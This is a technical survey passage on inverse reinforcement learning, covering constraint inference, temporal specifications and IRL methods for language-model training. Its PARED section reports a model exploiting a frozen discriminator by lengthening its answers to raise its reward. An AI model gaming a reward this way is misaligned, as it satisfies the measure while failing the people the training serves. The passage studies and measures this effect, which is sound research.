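The algorithm needs a stopping rule because forbidding an unvisited state never lowers the likelihood, so it could otherwise forbid everything the demonstrator didn't happen to visit. Choosing the best set of a given size is hard, but the greedy choice always removes at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the probability that the best set would remove. This is a standard result for problems in which the benefits of the chosen items overlap.

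In the example of the driver with two routes, suppose the reward is known to be minus the travel time in minutes, with τ = 1. Without constraints, the model expects the driver to take the faster route A on 88 percent of trips. If all ten trips had been on B, the probability of that record would be about one in 1.7 billion, and forbidding A would raise it to 1. But the actual driver took A twice, and even one trip on A rules out the constraint. Inferring a hard constraint therefore requires demonstrators who never break it.

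A soft constraint can explain the trips exactly. If the driver wants to save time but may cross at most 0.2 hills per trip on average, the best policy is to take A on 20 percent of trips. A driver with no limit and a penalty of h = 2 would be indifferent between the routes, so that explanation also fits. The two drivers would behave differently if a new road had three hills and saved nine minutes compared with a flat one. The driver with the penalty would always take the new road, since the penalty for three hills is equivalent to only six minutes, while the driver with the limit could take it on at most one trip in 15.

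Liu and colleagues illustrate the same point with hard constraints. The shortest path earns 10 and passes through a particular state, while another path earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrator always takes the second path. A constraint forbidding the state would explain this, and so would any penalty above 1, such as 1.5. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, a planner with the 1.5 penalty goes through the state, because the shortest path still earns 8.5 after the penalty. A planner with the constraint still avoids the state.

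A constraint transfers better when the demonstrator was following a real prohibition, such as a rule against driving through a playground. If the demonstrator merely disliked the state, the constraint transfers worse, because it makes the planner avoid the state however bad the alternatives are. The original demonstrations don't show which case applies, so deciding requires other knowledge or demonstrations in which avoiding the state is harder in some cases than in others.

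### Constraints as neural networks

With continuous states, a program can't test each state separately. Shehryar Malik and colleagues (2021) train a network φ(s,a) that outputs the probability that an action is allowed. The probability that a whole trajectory is allowed is the product of these outputs, and its cost is minus the logarithm of the product. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximize the known reward while keeping the cost low.
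2. Raise φ on the demonstrator's state-action pairs and lower it on the policy's.

If the policy takes a shortcut that the demonstrator never uses, φ falls along that shortcut and the policy has to find another route. An extra penalty keeps φ close to 1 wherever possible, for the same reason that the greedy algorithm stops early. Where the policy and the demonstrator visit the same states, the two updates in step 2 conflict, which slows training and can make safe states look forbidden.

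Malik and colleagues found that the learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards. Later researchers used modified MuJoCo tasks, such as one in which a simulated cheetah must keep its position above −3 on one axis. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark built from recordings of German highways, in which the learner should discover a speed limit of 40 meters per second or a minimum distance of 20 meters between cars. The researchers chose these limits, so the tests are better evidence of whether a method can recover a known rule than of which rules human drivers follow.

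Several later methods deal with limited or random data. In stochastic environments, causal entropy replaces path entropy so that the learner doesn't mistake a chance outcome for a constraint violation. Dimitris Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) compute a posterior over constraints on small grids. Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2024) let the user set a confidence level and return a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one.

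The method of David Lindner and colleagues (2024) works even when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown. It assumes that the demonstrators all obey the same limits, and it allows only policies whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs. If one driver averages 0.2 hills per trip and another averages 0.8, a mixture of their policies that averages 0.5 is also allowed, because the limits apply to averages. The rule is very conservative and may exclude good behavior that nobody demonstrated.

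Inferring the reward and the constraints together is harder because many combinations explain the same behavior. One can instead run ordinary IRL and treat the result as the known reward minus a penalty. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found this made learning more stable, but the result transfers as a penalty would.

### Tasks with memory

Some goals depend on what happened earlier. If the task is to fetch a key and then open a door, a robot that goes to the door first passes through the same squares as one that gets the key first. If the reward depends only on the current square and there is no discounting, both routes earn the same total. Adding "has the key" to the state solves the problem, but the designer must already know that the key matters.

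Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018) infer the rule itself. They look for a specification, a yes-or-no test of the whole trajectory, in a list of candidates. Let p be the probability that a robot acting at random passes the test, and q the fraction of the N demonstrations that pass. The maximum entropy model that matches q multiplies the random robot's probability of each passing trajectory by q/p, and of each failing trajectory by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If q is at least p, the demonstrations are therefore

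(q/p)^(Nq) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(N(1 − q))

times as probable as under random behavior. A specification scores well if the demonstrations nearly always satisfy it and random behavior rarely does.

Suppose ten demonstrations all fetch the key and then open the door, and compare three candidates:

| Specification | Random robot passes (p) | Likelihood compared with random behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 30% | 170 thousand |
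| Reach the key and the door in any order | 10% | 10 billion |
| Reach the key, then the door | 5% | 10 trillion |

The third candidate is about a thousand times as likely as the second. If one of the ten demonstrations had gone to the door first, the third would still be about twice as likely. But a rule that describes the exact path of every demonstration would score higher than all three, so the answer depends on which rules are on the list and the prior the analyst gives them.

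The algorithm shortens its search by using logical implications between specifications. Any trajectory that satisfies "the key, then the door" also satisfies "the key and the door", so p can't be higher for the stricter rule, and the search can skip candidates that can't be the best. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and had to dry off first if it got wet. Designers can also combine specifications, joining "avoid lava" and "reach the charger" with "and", without deciding how much reward each is worth.

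When outcomes are random, the 2018 model can attribute lucky outcomes to the demonstrator's choices, as the first maximum entropy method did. In 2020, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia replaced the 2018 model with a version based on causal entropy.

A reward machine represents memory as a diagram. Each node stands for a stage of the task, and events such as "reached the key" move the agent from one node to another and may give a reward. The door task needs three nodes, for the stages before the key, between the key and the door, and after the door.

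Mohamad Louai Shehab, Antoine Aspeel and Necmiye Ozay (2025) showed how to infer the machine from behavior. Suppose the key is at the left end of a corridor and the door is at the right. From the middle, a demonstrator usually walks left without the key and right with it. The two histories end at the same square but lead to different choices, so they must correspond to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find a machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different nodes.

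They proved that this recovers the true machine, up to changes that no behavior could reveal, if the observer knows the demonstrator's choices after every sequence of events up to a certain length. That length grows with the size of the environment and of the machine. The observer must also know in advance which events could matter. If nobody records whether the demonstrator has visited the key, the walks left and right look like random choices by someone indifferent to direction.

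## From 2012: avoiding the inner loop, and learning offline

Many of the methods so far have an inner loop that solves a full planning or reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Rawat and Rust count the operations this takes when the dynamics are known: one pass of the Bellman equation over every state takes about |A||S|². With five actions and three state variables of ten values each, there are 1,000 states and one pass takes 5 million operations. If γ = 0.99, each pass shrinks the error by at least 1 percent, so about 460 passes, or 2.3 billion operations, cut it to a hundredth. A thousand reward updates then take 2.3 trillion operations, which is still feasible. But adding three more such variables makes a million states, and every pass then takes a million times as many operations.

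Hotz and Miller had avoided this loop in 1993 by estimating the demonstrator's future behavior from the data. Edouard Klein and colleagues (2012) brought a similar idea to machine learning. They estimate the feature expectations R(s,a) of taking action a and then behaving like the demonstrator. Each action gets the score w·R(s,a), and they train an ordinary classifier to find weights w that give the demonstrator's action the highest score. These are also the reward weights, so the method never solves for an optimal policy. R(s,a) is hard to estimate for actions the demonstrator never takes, because the recordings don't show what would follow.

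### Learning Q instead of the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the loop by training a single network for the soft Q-function. The softmax formula turns Q into a policy, and the soft Bellman equation, read backwards, turns it into a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

GAIL's two-player problem over rewards and policies then becomes a maximization over Q alone:

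E_E[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] ) ] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The first term averages the implied reward over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The second is the most that any policy could earn under that reward, including the bonus for randomness. Training therefore adjusts Q so that the demonstrator comes as close as possible to the best policy. The function φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) penalizes large rewards. The objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also global, although training a neural network's weights can still get stuck at a worse solution.

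The driver with two routes makes only one decision, so Q equals the reward. Without the penalty, the gap between the routes is log 4 and h is 3.39, as in Rust's model. With α = 0.5, the best values are 0.15 for route B and −0.60 for route A. These values give h = 2.75 and a predicted choice of B on only 68 percent of trips. The penalty helps keep training stable, but it makes the driver's preference look weaker than it is.

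With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn nearly matched the demonstrators at controlling simulated bodies. On Humanoid, it scored 5,227, while the demonstrator scored 5,313 and GAIL scored 233. On Hopper, its implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but this only tests them under the original dynamics. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics and don't transfer easily.

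Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, had already tried an even simpler method that doesn't learn a reward at all. It puts the demonstrations into the memory of a standard Q-learning program with a reward of 1, and adds the learner's own experiences with a reward of 0. Each training batch takes half its data from each source. Q-learning passes value backwards from the demonstrated states, so a learner that has strayed gets credit for actions that lead back to them. Once the learner behaves like the demonstrator, the same behavior appears in memory with both rewards, but the equal split keeps that behavior's average reward from falling below one half.

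In a racing game, Reddy and colleagues started the car sideways, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, behavioral cloning −45 and GAIL −97, compared with 480 for the demonstrator. From the usual starting position, cloning scored 698 and SQIL 704, so SQIL's advantage came from its ability to recover. SQIL can't estimate h or anything else about preferences, because its only rewards are the two constants.

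### Starting from the demonstrator's states

When the dynamics are unknown, the inner loop also has to explore. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, and only one of the roughly one million paths ends in a reward. A learner that starts from the first step may have to try most of them, and then search again when the reward moves. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, for a task with T steps and |A| actions at each step, standard IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions even to come within half the maximum possible value of the demonstrator's performance.

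The demonstrations already show which states are worth reaching, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner there. One of their algorithms works backwards:

1. Place the learner in a state that the demonstrator reached at the last step, and learn what to do there.
2. Move one step earlier. Try random actions from the demonstrator's states, and finish each run with the policies already learned for the later steps.
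3. Choose the policy for this step that makes the rest of the run hardest to distinguish from the demonstrator's, under any reward in the allowed class.
4. Repeat back to the first step.

In the 20-step task, the learner compares two actions at each of 20 points instead of searching a million paths. The general bound on interactions per step grows with T³|A|², so the total is polynomial.

The drawback is that small errors can build up, as in behavioral cloning, because the learner practices only from the demonstrator's states. The loss is guaranteed to be at most ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average training error and T is the number of steps, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in the worst case. With ε̄ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner could lose 10 points of reward. A bound of ε̄T, which grows linearly with T like the one for standard IRL, would limit the loss to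 0.1.

Behavioral cloning has the same quadratic worst case, but the backward algorithm can do better because it accounts for what the learner will do later. For example, a walkway might have three lanes, with a dangerous bottom lane and a demonstrator who stays in the middle. If the learner's second step sometimes drifts down, the practice runs reveal this, and the algorithm moves the learner to the top lane first, whereas a clone would stay in the middle like the demonstrator.

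Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, can mix training episodes that start in the demonstrator's states with episodes that start in the usual ones. It learned faster than a strong adversarial baseline in four of five simulated environments. But it needs a simulator that can put the learner in any state, and *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is impractical for many robots.

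*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by relaxing the inner loop's goal. The learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator on average over the temporary rewards it meets, rather than find the best policy for each one. If those rewards are chosen to expose differences between the two and the learner still matches the demonstrator, it can't do much worse under the true reward.

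The first algorithm, HyPE, trains the Q-function on a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's data, so good states have known values from the start. The second, HyPER, learns a model of the dynamics and restarts from the demonstrator's states inside that model. On simulated bodies, both needed fewer interactions than the methods they were compared with. In a large maze crossed by a four-legged robot, HyPE beat behavioral cloning only when it could also reset the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without resetting the real environment, and matched it with about a tenth of the interaction.

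FILTER scored zero in this maze, although the 2023 paper had reported record results there. Ren and colleagues explain that those earlier runs also trained on the demonstrator's data. So in mazes this hard, the learner needed the demonstrator's actions as well as good starting states.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

Faster exploration helps a machine imitate, but someone who wants to reuse the reward needs a good estimate of it. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep an explicit reward network and shorten the inner loop to a single step. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, repeats three operations:

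1. Estimate the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward, and replace the policy with the softmax of those values.
2. Record one run of the new policy and pick one demonstration.
3. Change the reward weights by a small step along the demonstration's total reward gradient minus the learner's.

The third operation is the maximum entropy update, except that the learner's policy isn't yet optimal for the reward. This causes little harm if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to optimal. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient of the likelihood falls in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. For a neural network reward, this means only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the likelihood. Such a point is the best solution if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

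They also repeated the disabled-ant test, which trains a new policy on a reward learned from a healthy ant. The new policy scored 188 with ML-IRL's reward, 156 with f-IRL's and −1 with IQ-Learn's, compared with 320 for the true reward. IQ-Learn's failure is the most informative result, because a Q-function includes the consequences of actions for a healthy body, and subtracting the estimated future value removes them only if that estimate and the Q-function are both accurate.

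PIRO, from Chen and colleagues, tries to guarantee that no reward update makes the demonstrations less likely. Let J(π; r) be the total reward of policy π, including the entropy bonus. After solving for the best policy π_old under the old reward, the theoretical version picks the new reward r that maximizes

J(π_E; r) − J(π_old; r) − Cε,

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues prove that this expression never exceeds the log likelihood of the demonstrations under r and equals it at the old reward. Raising the expression must therefore raise the likelihood.

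The constant C makes this guarantee almost empty. A change of at most ε in each reward can raise the first two terms together by no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), while the penalty is at least 2|A|ε/(1 − γ)², which is always larger. The best choice is therefore to leave the reward unchanged, which is why the likelihood never falls. PIRO uses a much smaller, adjustable penalty and an approximate policy, so it has no such guarantee and the case for it rests on experiments. In these, the learners had one demonstration per task, except on the pen task, where they had ten.

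| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 1,063 | 254 | 44 |

PIRO had the highest score on eight of nine tasks, and its training curves were steadier than most. It took 96 to 178 seconds per round, longer than most of the other methods. On the pen task it still reached less than a quarter of the demonstrator's score.

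### Why a fixed dataset leaves rewards open

All these methods let the learner act during training, except Klein and colleagues' classifier and a version of IQ-Learn that trains only on recordings. A hospital can't try out treatments to see whether an inferred reward makes sense, so it needs offline IRL, which works only from existing records.

Suppose a driver passes a side street a thousand times and never turns into it. The record shows that turning has a low Q-value, but not whether the street is unpleasant or is pleasant but ends at a locked gate. A learner with a car could find out by turning once. A neural network trained only on the record will still assign the street some reward, and if that reward is too high, a planner may send the car down it.

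*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) handles this by estimating two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains rewards that explain the driver's behavior wherever the side street might lead. The larger set adds rewards that explain it only under some possibilities, such as the locked gate. To test a candidate reward, the algorithm computes the highest and lowest Q-values over all the dynamics that fit the data. The gap between the two sets shows how much the missing data matters.

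Other methods pick one reward and plan cautiously. In 2023, Siliang Zeng and colleagues extended ML-IRL to fixed datasets by learning a model of the dynamics and penalizing actions whose outcomes the model can't predict well. If the model predicts the side street will save four minutes but the uncertainty penalty is equivalent to five, the planner stays on the main road. *CLARE* (2023) also learns a model, but Chen and colleagues classify it as conservative in the reward instead of the policy. Caution protects these methods against bad guesses, but it also leads them to treat an unrecorded street much like a disliked one.

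Learning a model of the dynamics is hard when there are many state variables. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) introduces GLADIUS, which needs only the recorded transitions. It trains a Q-network with two losses. The first is the usual log loss on the demonstrator's choices, which determines the gaps between the Q-values in each state but not their level. The second applies to an anchor action, whose reward is known. The action's Q-value must equal that reward plus γE[V(s')], and the loss is the squared difference.

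A single recorded transition shows only one possible next state, so even a correct Q-value can have a large error. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and γ is close to 1, a correct Q-value misses by 5 each time, for an average squared error of 25. Minimizing this error directly would distort Q to make the future look less random. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, E[V(s')], and subtracts that network's squared error. That error is also 25 here, so the correct Q-value has a corrected loss of zero. The reward for every other action is Q(s,a) minus γ times the second network's prediction.

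Kang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradient training can't get stuck at a bad solution, even for rewards that aren't weighted sums of features. The statistical error falls in proportion to 1/√N with N records, so halving it takes four times as much data. On simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including some with very many state variables, GLADIUS matched or beat the existing methods. A wrong anchor reward still spoils the estimates, as in the machine example, and the second loss has no data in states where nobody takes the anchor action.

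All these methods represent the reward for an action as a single number. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a probability distribution instead, and compares the whole distribution of total rewards. A policy that always earns 10 and one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same mean, so a method that compares means can't tell them apart. The paper uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for any given total, the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed it. Anyone who prefers more reward to less would then choose the demonstrator's results, whatever their attitude to risk. But a demonstrator who cares only about averages behaves the same under every distribution with the same mean, so the inferred shape of the distribution then comes from the model's assumptions.

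### Is inverse reinforcement learning harder than reinforcement learning?

Kang and colleagues conclude that recovering a reward is strictly harder than imitation, because imitation needs only their first loss. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, make the other comparison. Like Metelli and colleagues, they aim to recover the whole feasible set of rewards that make the demonstrator optimal. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, each of these has the form

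r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s')] − A(s,a).

V can be any function of the state and the time step. A is zero for the demonstrator's actions and at least zero for all others. Choosing V and A determines one reward, so the learner only has to estimate the demonstrator's actions and the dynamics needed to compute E[V(s')].

Their offline algorithm subtracts a safety margin from each estimated reward, and the margin is larger where there is less data. With high probability, the estimate r̂ is then never above the true reward r. Let π be the best policy for r, and suppose that r̂ gives π a total within ε of the correct one. A planner then finds a policy π̂ that is within ε' of optimal for r̂. Writing J(π; r) for the total reward, now without an entropy bonus,

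J(π̂; r) ≥ J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) − ε' ≥ J(π; r) − ε − ε'.

So the planner loses at most ε + ε' of the true reward, even if r̂ is badly wrong in places that π never visits.

How much data this takes depends on coverage, the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the dataset. If π spends 10 percent of its time on a bridge that makes up 1 percent of the records, the ratio is at least 10. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed is polynomial in this ratio and the size of the problem, and nearly as small as possible. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning relies on the same condition, which is why Zhao and colleagues call IRL "not much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning in a certain sense. The result covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.

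Recordings of only the demonstrator cover the demonstrator's own policy perfectly, so the ratio is 1. If the bridge closes and the best remaining route uses a street that nobody drove, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

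## From 2024: inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Offline methods have to estimate where an unrecorded action would lead, but in text generation the result is known, because choosing a word only adds it to the existing text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP whose reward is missing. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The dynamics are deterministic, so from "The color of the sky", the action "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is". With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer has the same value whether it is 300 or 300,000 tokens long, while a lower γ favors short answers.

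The language model is the policy. After training it on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, adjusting it to maximize

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

over the tokens of those answers. This supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning, so errors can build up in the same way: in training the model continues other people's text, but in use it continues its own, mistakes included.

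A demonstration is a single good answer, so the learner must infer what makes it better than other possible answers. A comparison shows two answers and which one a person prefers, so developers can fit a reward to it directly with T-REX's ranking loss, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn, which trains a Q-function instead of a reward, to text. For each token of a demonstration, their version minimizes

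λ [ V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s') ]² − log π(a | s).

The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the soft Bellman equation, so the first term penalizes large rewards. A language model's scores for each possible next token can serve as Q-values, so no second network is needed. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain the overall level of these scores, because adding 5 to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. The penalty uses that level to connect each token with the text that follows.

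The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on summarization, translation and school mathematics, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. IQ-Learn performed slightly better than fine-tuning and made the T5 models' answers clearly more varied. On the smallest T5 model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL, the adversarial method. GAIL also had to start from a fine-tuned model and was very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2.

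Training the model on its own text added variety but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues' explanation is that the model can only add tokens, so it can't correct a wrong one the way a car can steer back after drifting out of its lane.

They also checked whether the implied rewards reflect quality. In a version that included some of the model's own text, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and its score was 0.64 for summaries (on one measure of word overlap) and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards computed the same way from a fine-tuned model had correlations near zero.

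### Training against one's own answers

Fine-tuning never shows the model a bad answer. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, uses the model's own answers for this purpose:

1. The current model, π_old, answers each prompt in the fine-tuning data.
2. A copy, π, trains on pairs of answers with the ranking loss, which treats the demonstration as better than the model's own answer. The reward for an answer y is τ log( π(y) / π_old(y) ).
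3. The copy replaces the current model. Return to step 1.

Suppose 80 percent of the demonstrated answers to a prompt ask for more information, but the model does so only half the time. With τ = 2, the model's share rises to 67 percent after one round and 74 percent after two, if each round finds the best solution. Further rounds bring it closer to 80 percent but never above it, so SPIN can't take the model beyond its demonstrations.

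Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same data. Four rounds of SPIN with 50,000 prompts raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. By the second round, the SPIN model had outscored one trained on 62,000 comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the ranking loss without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human, but an OpenAI model generated them.

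Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, reached a similar algorithm from maximum-likelihood IRL. They look for the reward r under which the demonstrations are most likely, assuming that the policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. That policy is a softmax weighted by the reference model:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

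SPIN is the special case in which the model rarely generates new answers. In Li and colleagues' runs, two rounds of SPIN raised the benchmark average by 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 in Chen and colleagues' paper. Generating answers more often made no real difference to the best average, which went from 61.02 to 61.03.

In a more encouraging experiment, they trained models on 10,000 preferred answers from a set of comparisons, without the rejected ones. On new pairs, the IRL-based models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while a fine-tuned model did the opposite.

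### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

RLHF first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, then fits a reward to comparisons. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits one reward to both kinds of data. Its method, AIHF, alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and updating the reward. Each update raises the reward of a demonstration, lowers the reward of one of the model's own answers, and takes a step to reduce the ranking loss on a comparison.

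Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. B appears in 80 of 100 demonstrations but wins only one of five comparisons. With τ = 1, the demonstrations imply that B's reward is higher by log 4, and the comparisons imply that it is lower by log 4. RLHF in effect adds the two rewards, so five comparisons count as much as a hundred demonstrations, and the model gives each answer half the time. The joint method pools the counts and gives B with probability (80 + 1)/(100 + 5), or 77 percent.

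AIHF scored higher than RLHF, DPO and SPIN on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Pooling makes sense when both kinds of data reflect the same preferences. If people write long answers but prefer to read short ones, the pooled reward will be a compromise between the two.

### Discriminators and critics

If people wrote the demonstrations and a model wrote the alternatives, a discriminator for text may learn to recognize the source of an answer instead of its quality. Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) reduces this risk by comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, so that both sets come from nearly the same source. The resulting reward stays fixed and is used to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model.

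Reasoning raises another difficulty because a demonstration usually contains only the final answer. Computing the answer's likelihood would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that might lead to it. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum because the model can generate any reasoning and receive a reward for the answer alone. In mathematics, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer, but tasks such as writing poetry have no such verifier.

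Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a critic instead. Their method, RARO, works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic, which is the same network in a second role, compares this answer with the expert's and picks the one it takes to be the expert's, or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, and the model earns 1 if the critic picks the model's answer. A tie can earn each of them part of the reward.
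4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the critic also practices on answers from earlier in training.

A critic given one answer at a time would eventually produce random outputs, like GAIL's discriminator, and make training unstable. Allowing ties between answers proved crucial.

On Countdown, a task of making 24 from four integers, RARO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than the best method without a verifier. Its accuracy nearly matched that of training with a real verifier. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over the best method without a verifier were 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in win rate against expert poems. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the win rate partly reflects its preferences.

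### PARED: eight features and a length trick

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) returned to a short list of features. Their method, PARED, describes an answer with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the answer's length, and the shares of five topics inferred from word counts. A logistic discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that the answer is a demonstration. The reward is log D. PARED refits the discriminator as the model changes, giving half the weight to recent answers and their matching demonstrations.

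Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The learner was the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. Another language model compared the trained learner's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts for each audience. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties.

| Method | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
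| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best as an addition to fine-tuning, although its 95 percent interval (83.0 to 88.2) overlaps with DPO's (78.9 to 84.7). Without fine-tuning, it did worse than fine-tuning alone and no better than the plain average of its two quality scores. On a second set of prompts, PARED alone beat fine-tuning, 71.7 percent to 56.1 percent. When the learner was Gemma 3 4B, the plain average reached 75.9 percent after fine-tuning and PARED only 61.8 percent. Learning the weights helped in one case and hurt in another. PARED also has information that fine-tuning lacks, because its quality scores come from a much larger model.

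The discriminator's scores also depended partly on which model wrote the answer. In a separate test, it scored a demonstration above an answer from GPT-OSS-20B in 87.5 percent of random pairs. The figure fell to 67.6 percent when GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one with the demonstration instructions and one without.

Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see how a model exploited the reward. In one run, they fitted the discriminator once and froze it. The discriminator gave length a positive weight, and the fine-tuned model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always scored the model's answers above the demonstrations, yet the win rate was only 58.1 percent. When they refitted the discriminator instead, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 percent.

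Removing length from the list of features worked almost as well. The frozen discriminator reached 83.7 percent and the refitted one 84.6 percent. Without length, PARED also reached 84.6 percent with no fine-tuning, though Wiliński and colleagues caution that these results come from a separate round of judging. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows in advance which feature the model will exploit.

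*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced VARL, a method for tasks where an answer can pass a verifier and still be poor, such as a program that works but is unreadable. A discriminator trained on demonstrations scores the answers that pass. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable. Training was steadier when it was given summarized features instead.

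In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues drop the discriminator. They use the internal activations of a frozen language model as features, and reward the learner for matching the average features of the demonstrations. This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, except that nobody has to choose the features. But the method lacks PARED's main advantage, because people can't tell from the activations which preferences were learned.

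### Recovering the reward of a trained model

Researchers can also apply IRL to a finished model to find out what its training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used maximum-margin IRL on models trained with RLHF. Their reward network turns a model's internal activations into a score. They tested the recovered rewards by using them to fine-tune models.

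A natural measure of success is how often the recovered reward scores the better of two answers higher. High accuracy shows that the reward can predict judgments on similar pairs, which is useful for monitoring or further training, but not that it describes the model's actual objective. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs only the worse answer contains a swear word. A reward that penalizes only swearing would rank at least those 90 correctly, but it would not penalize a politely worded threat. The spinning robot arm had also learned from a reward that ranked nearly all new pairs correctly.

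Rewards for individual tokens are even less certain. Each text can be generated in only one order, so potential shaping can use any function of the text so far. With γ = 1, shaping can move all of an answer's reward to the last token, or spread it evenly, without changing the optimal policy. Behavior can at most determine the total reward for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. A map of a model's inferred rewards for each word therefore depends on the analyst's assumptions.

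If someone has the model from before and after RLHF, the softmax formula gives that total directly as τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant, provided training found the optimal policy. IRL is then useful mainly if it expresses this number in terms a person can understand.

### Does a reward add anything to imitation?

The case against uses the same formula. If the reward can be any function of the answer, then every policy that gives each answer some probability is optimal for some reward. Finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely is then the same as finding the policy that does, which is fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' update for SPIN-like training also shows this. It raises the log probability of a demonstration and lowers that of one of the model's own answers, but the lowering term averages to zero over fresh answers because probabilities must sum to 1. Any improvement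 over fine-tuning must come from differences between the practical algorithm and this update, such as reusing old answers. The usual argument that rewards transfer to new dynamics doesn't apply either, because adding a token has the same effect in every conversation.

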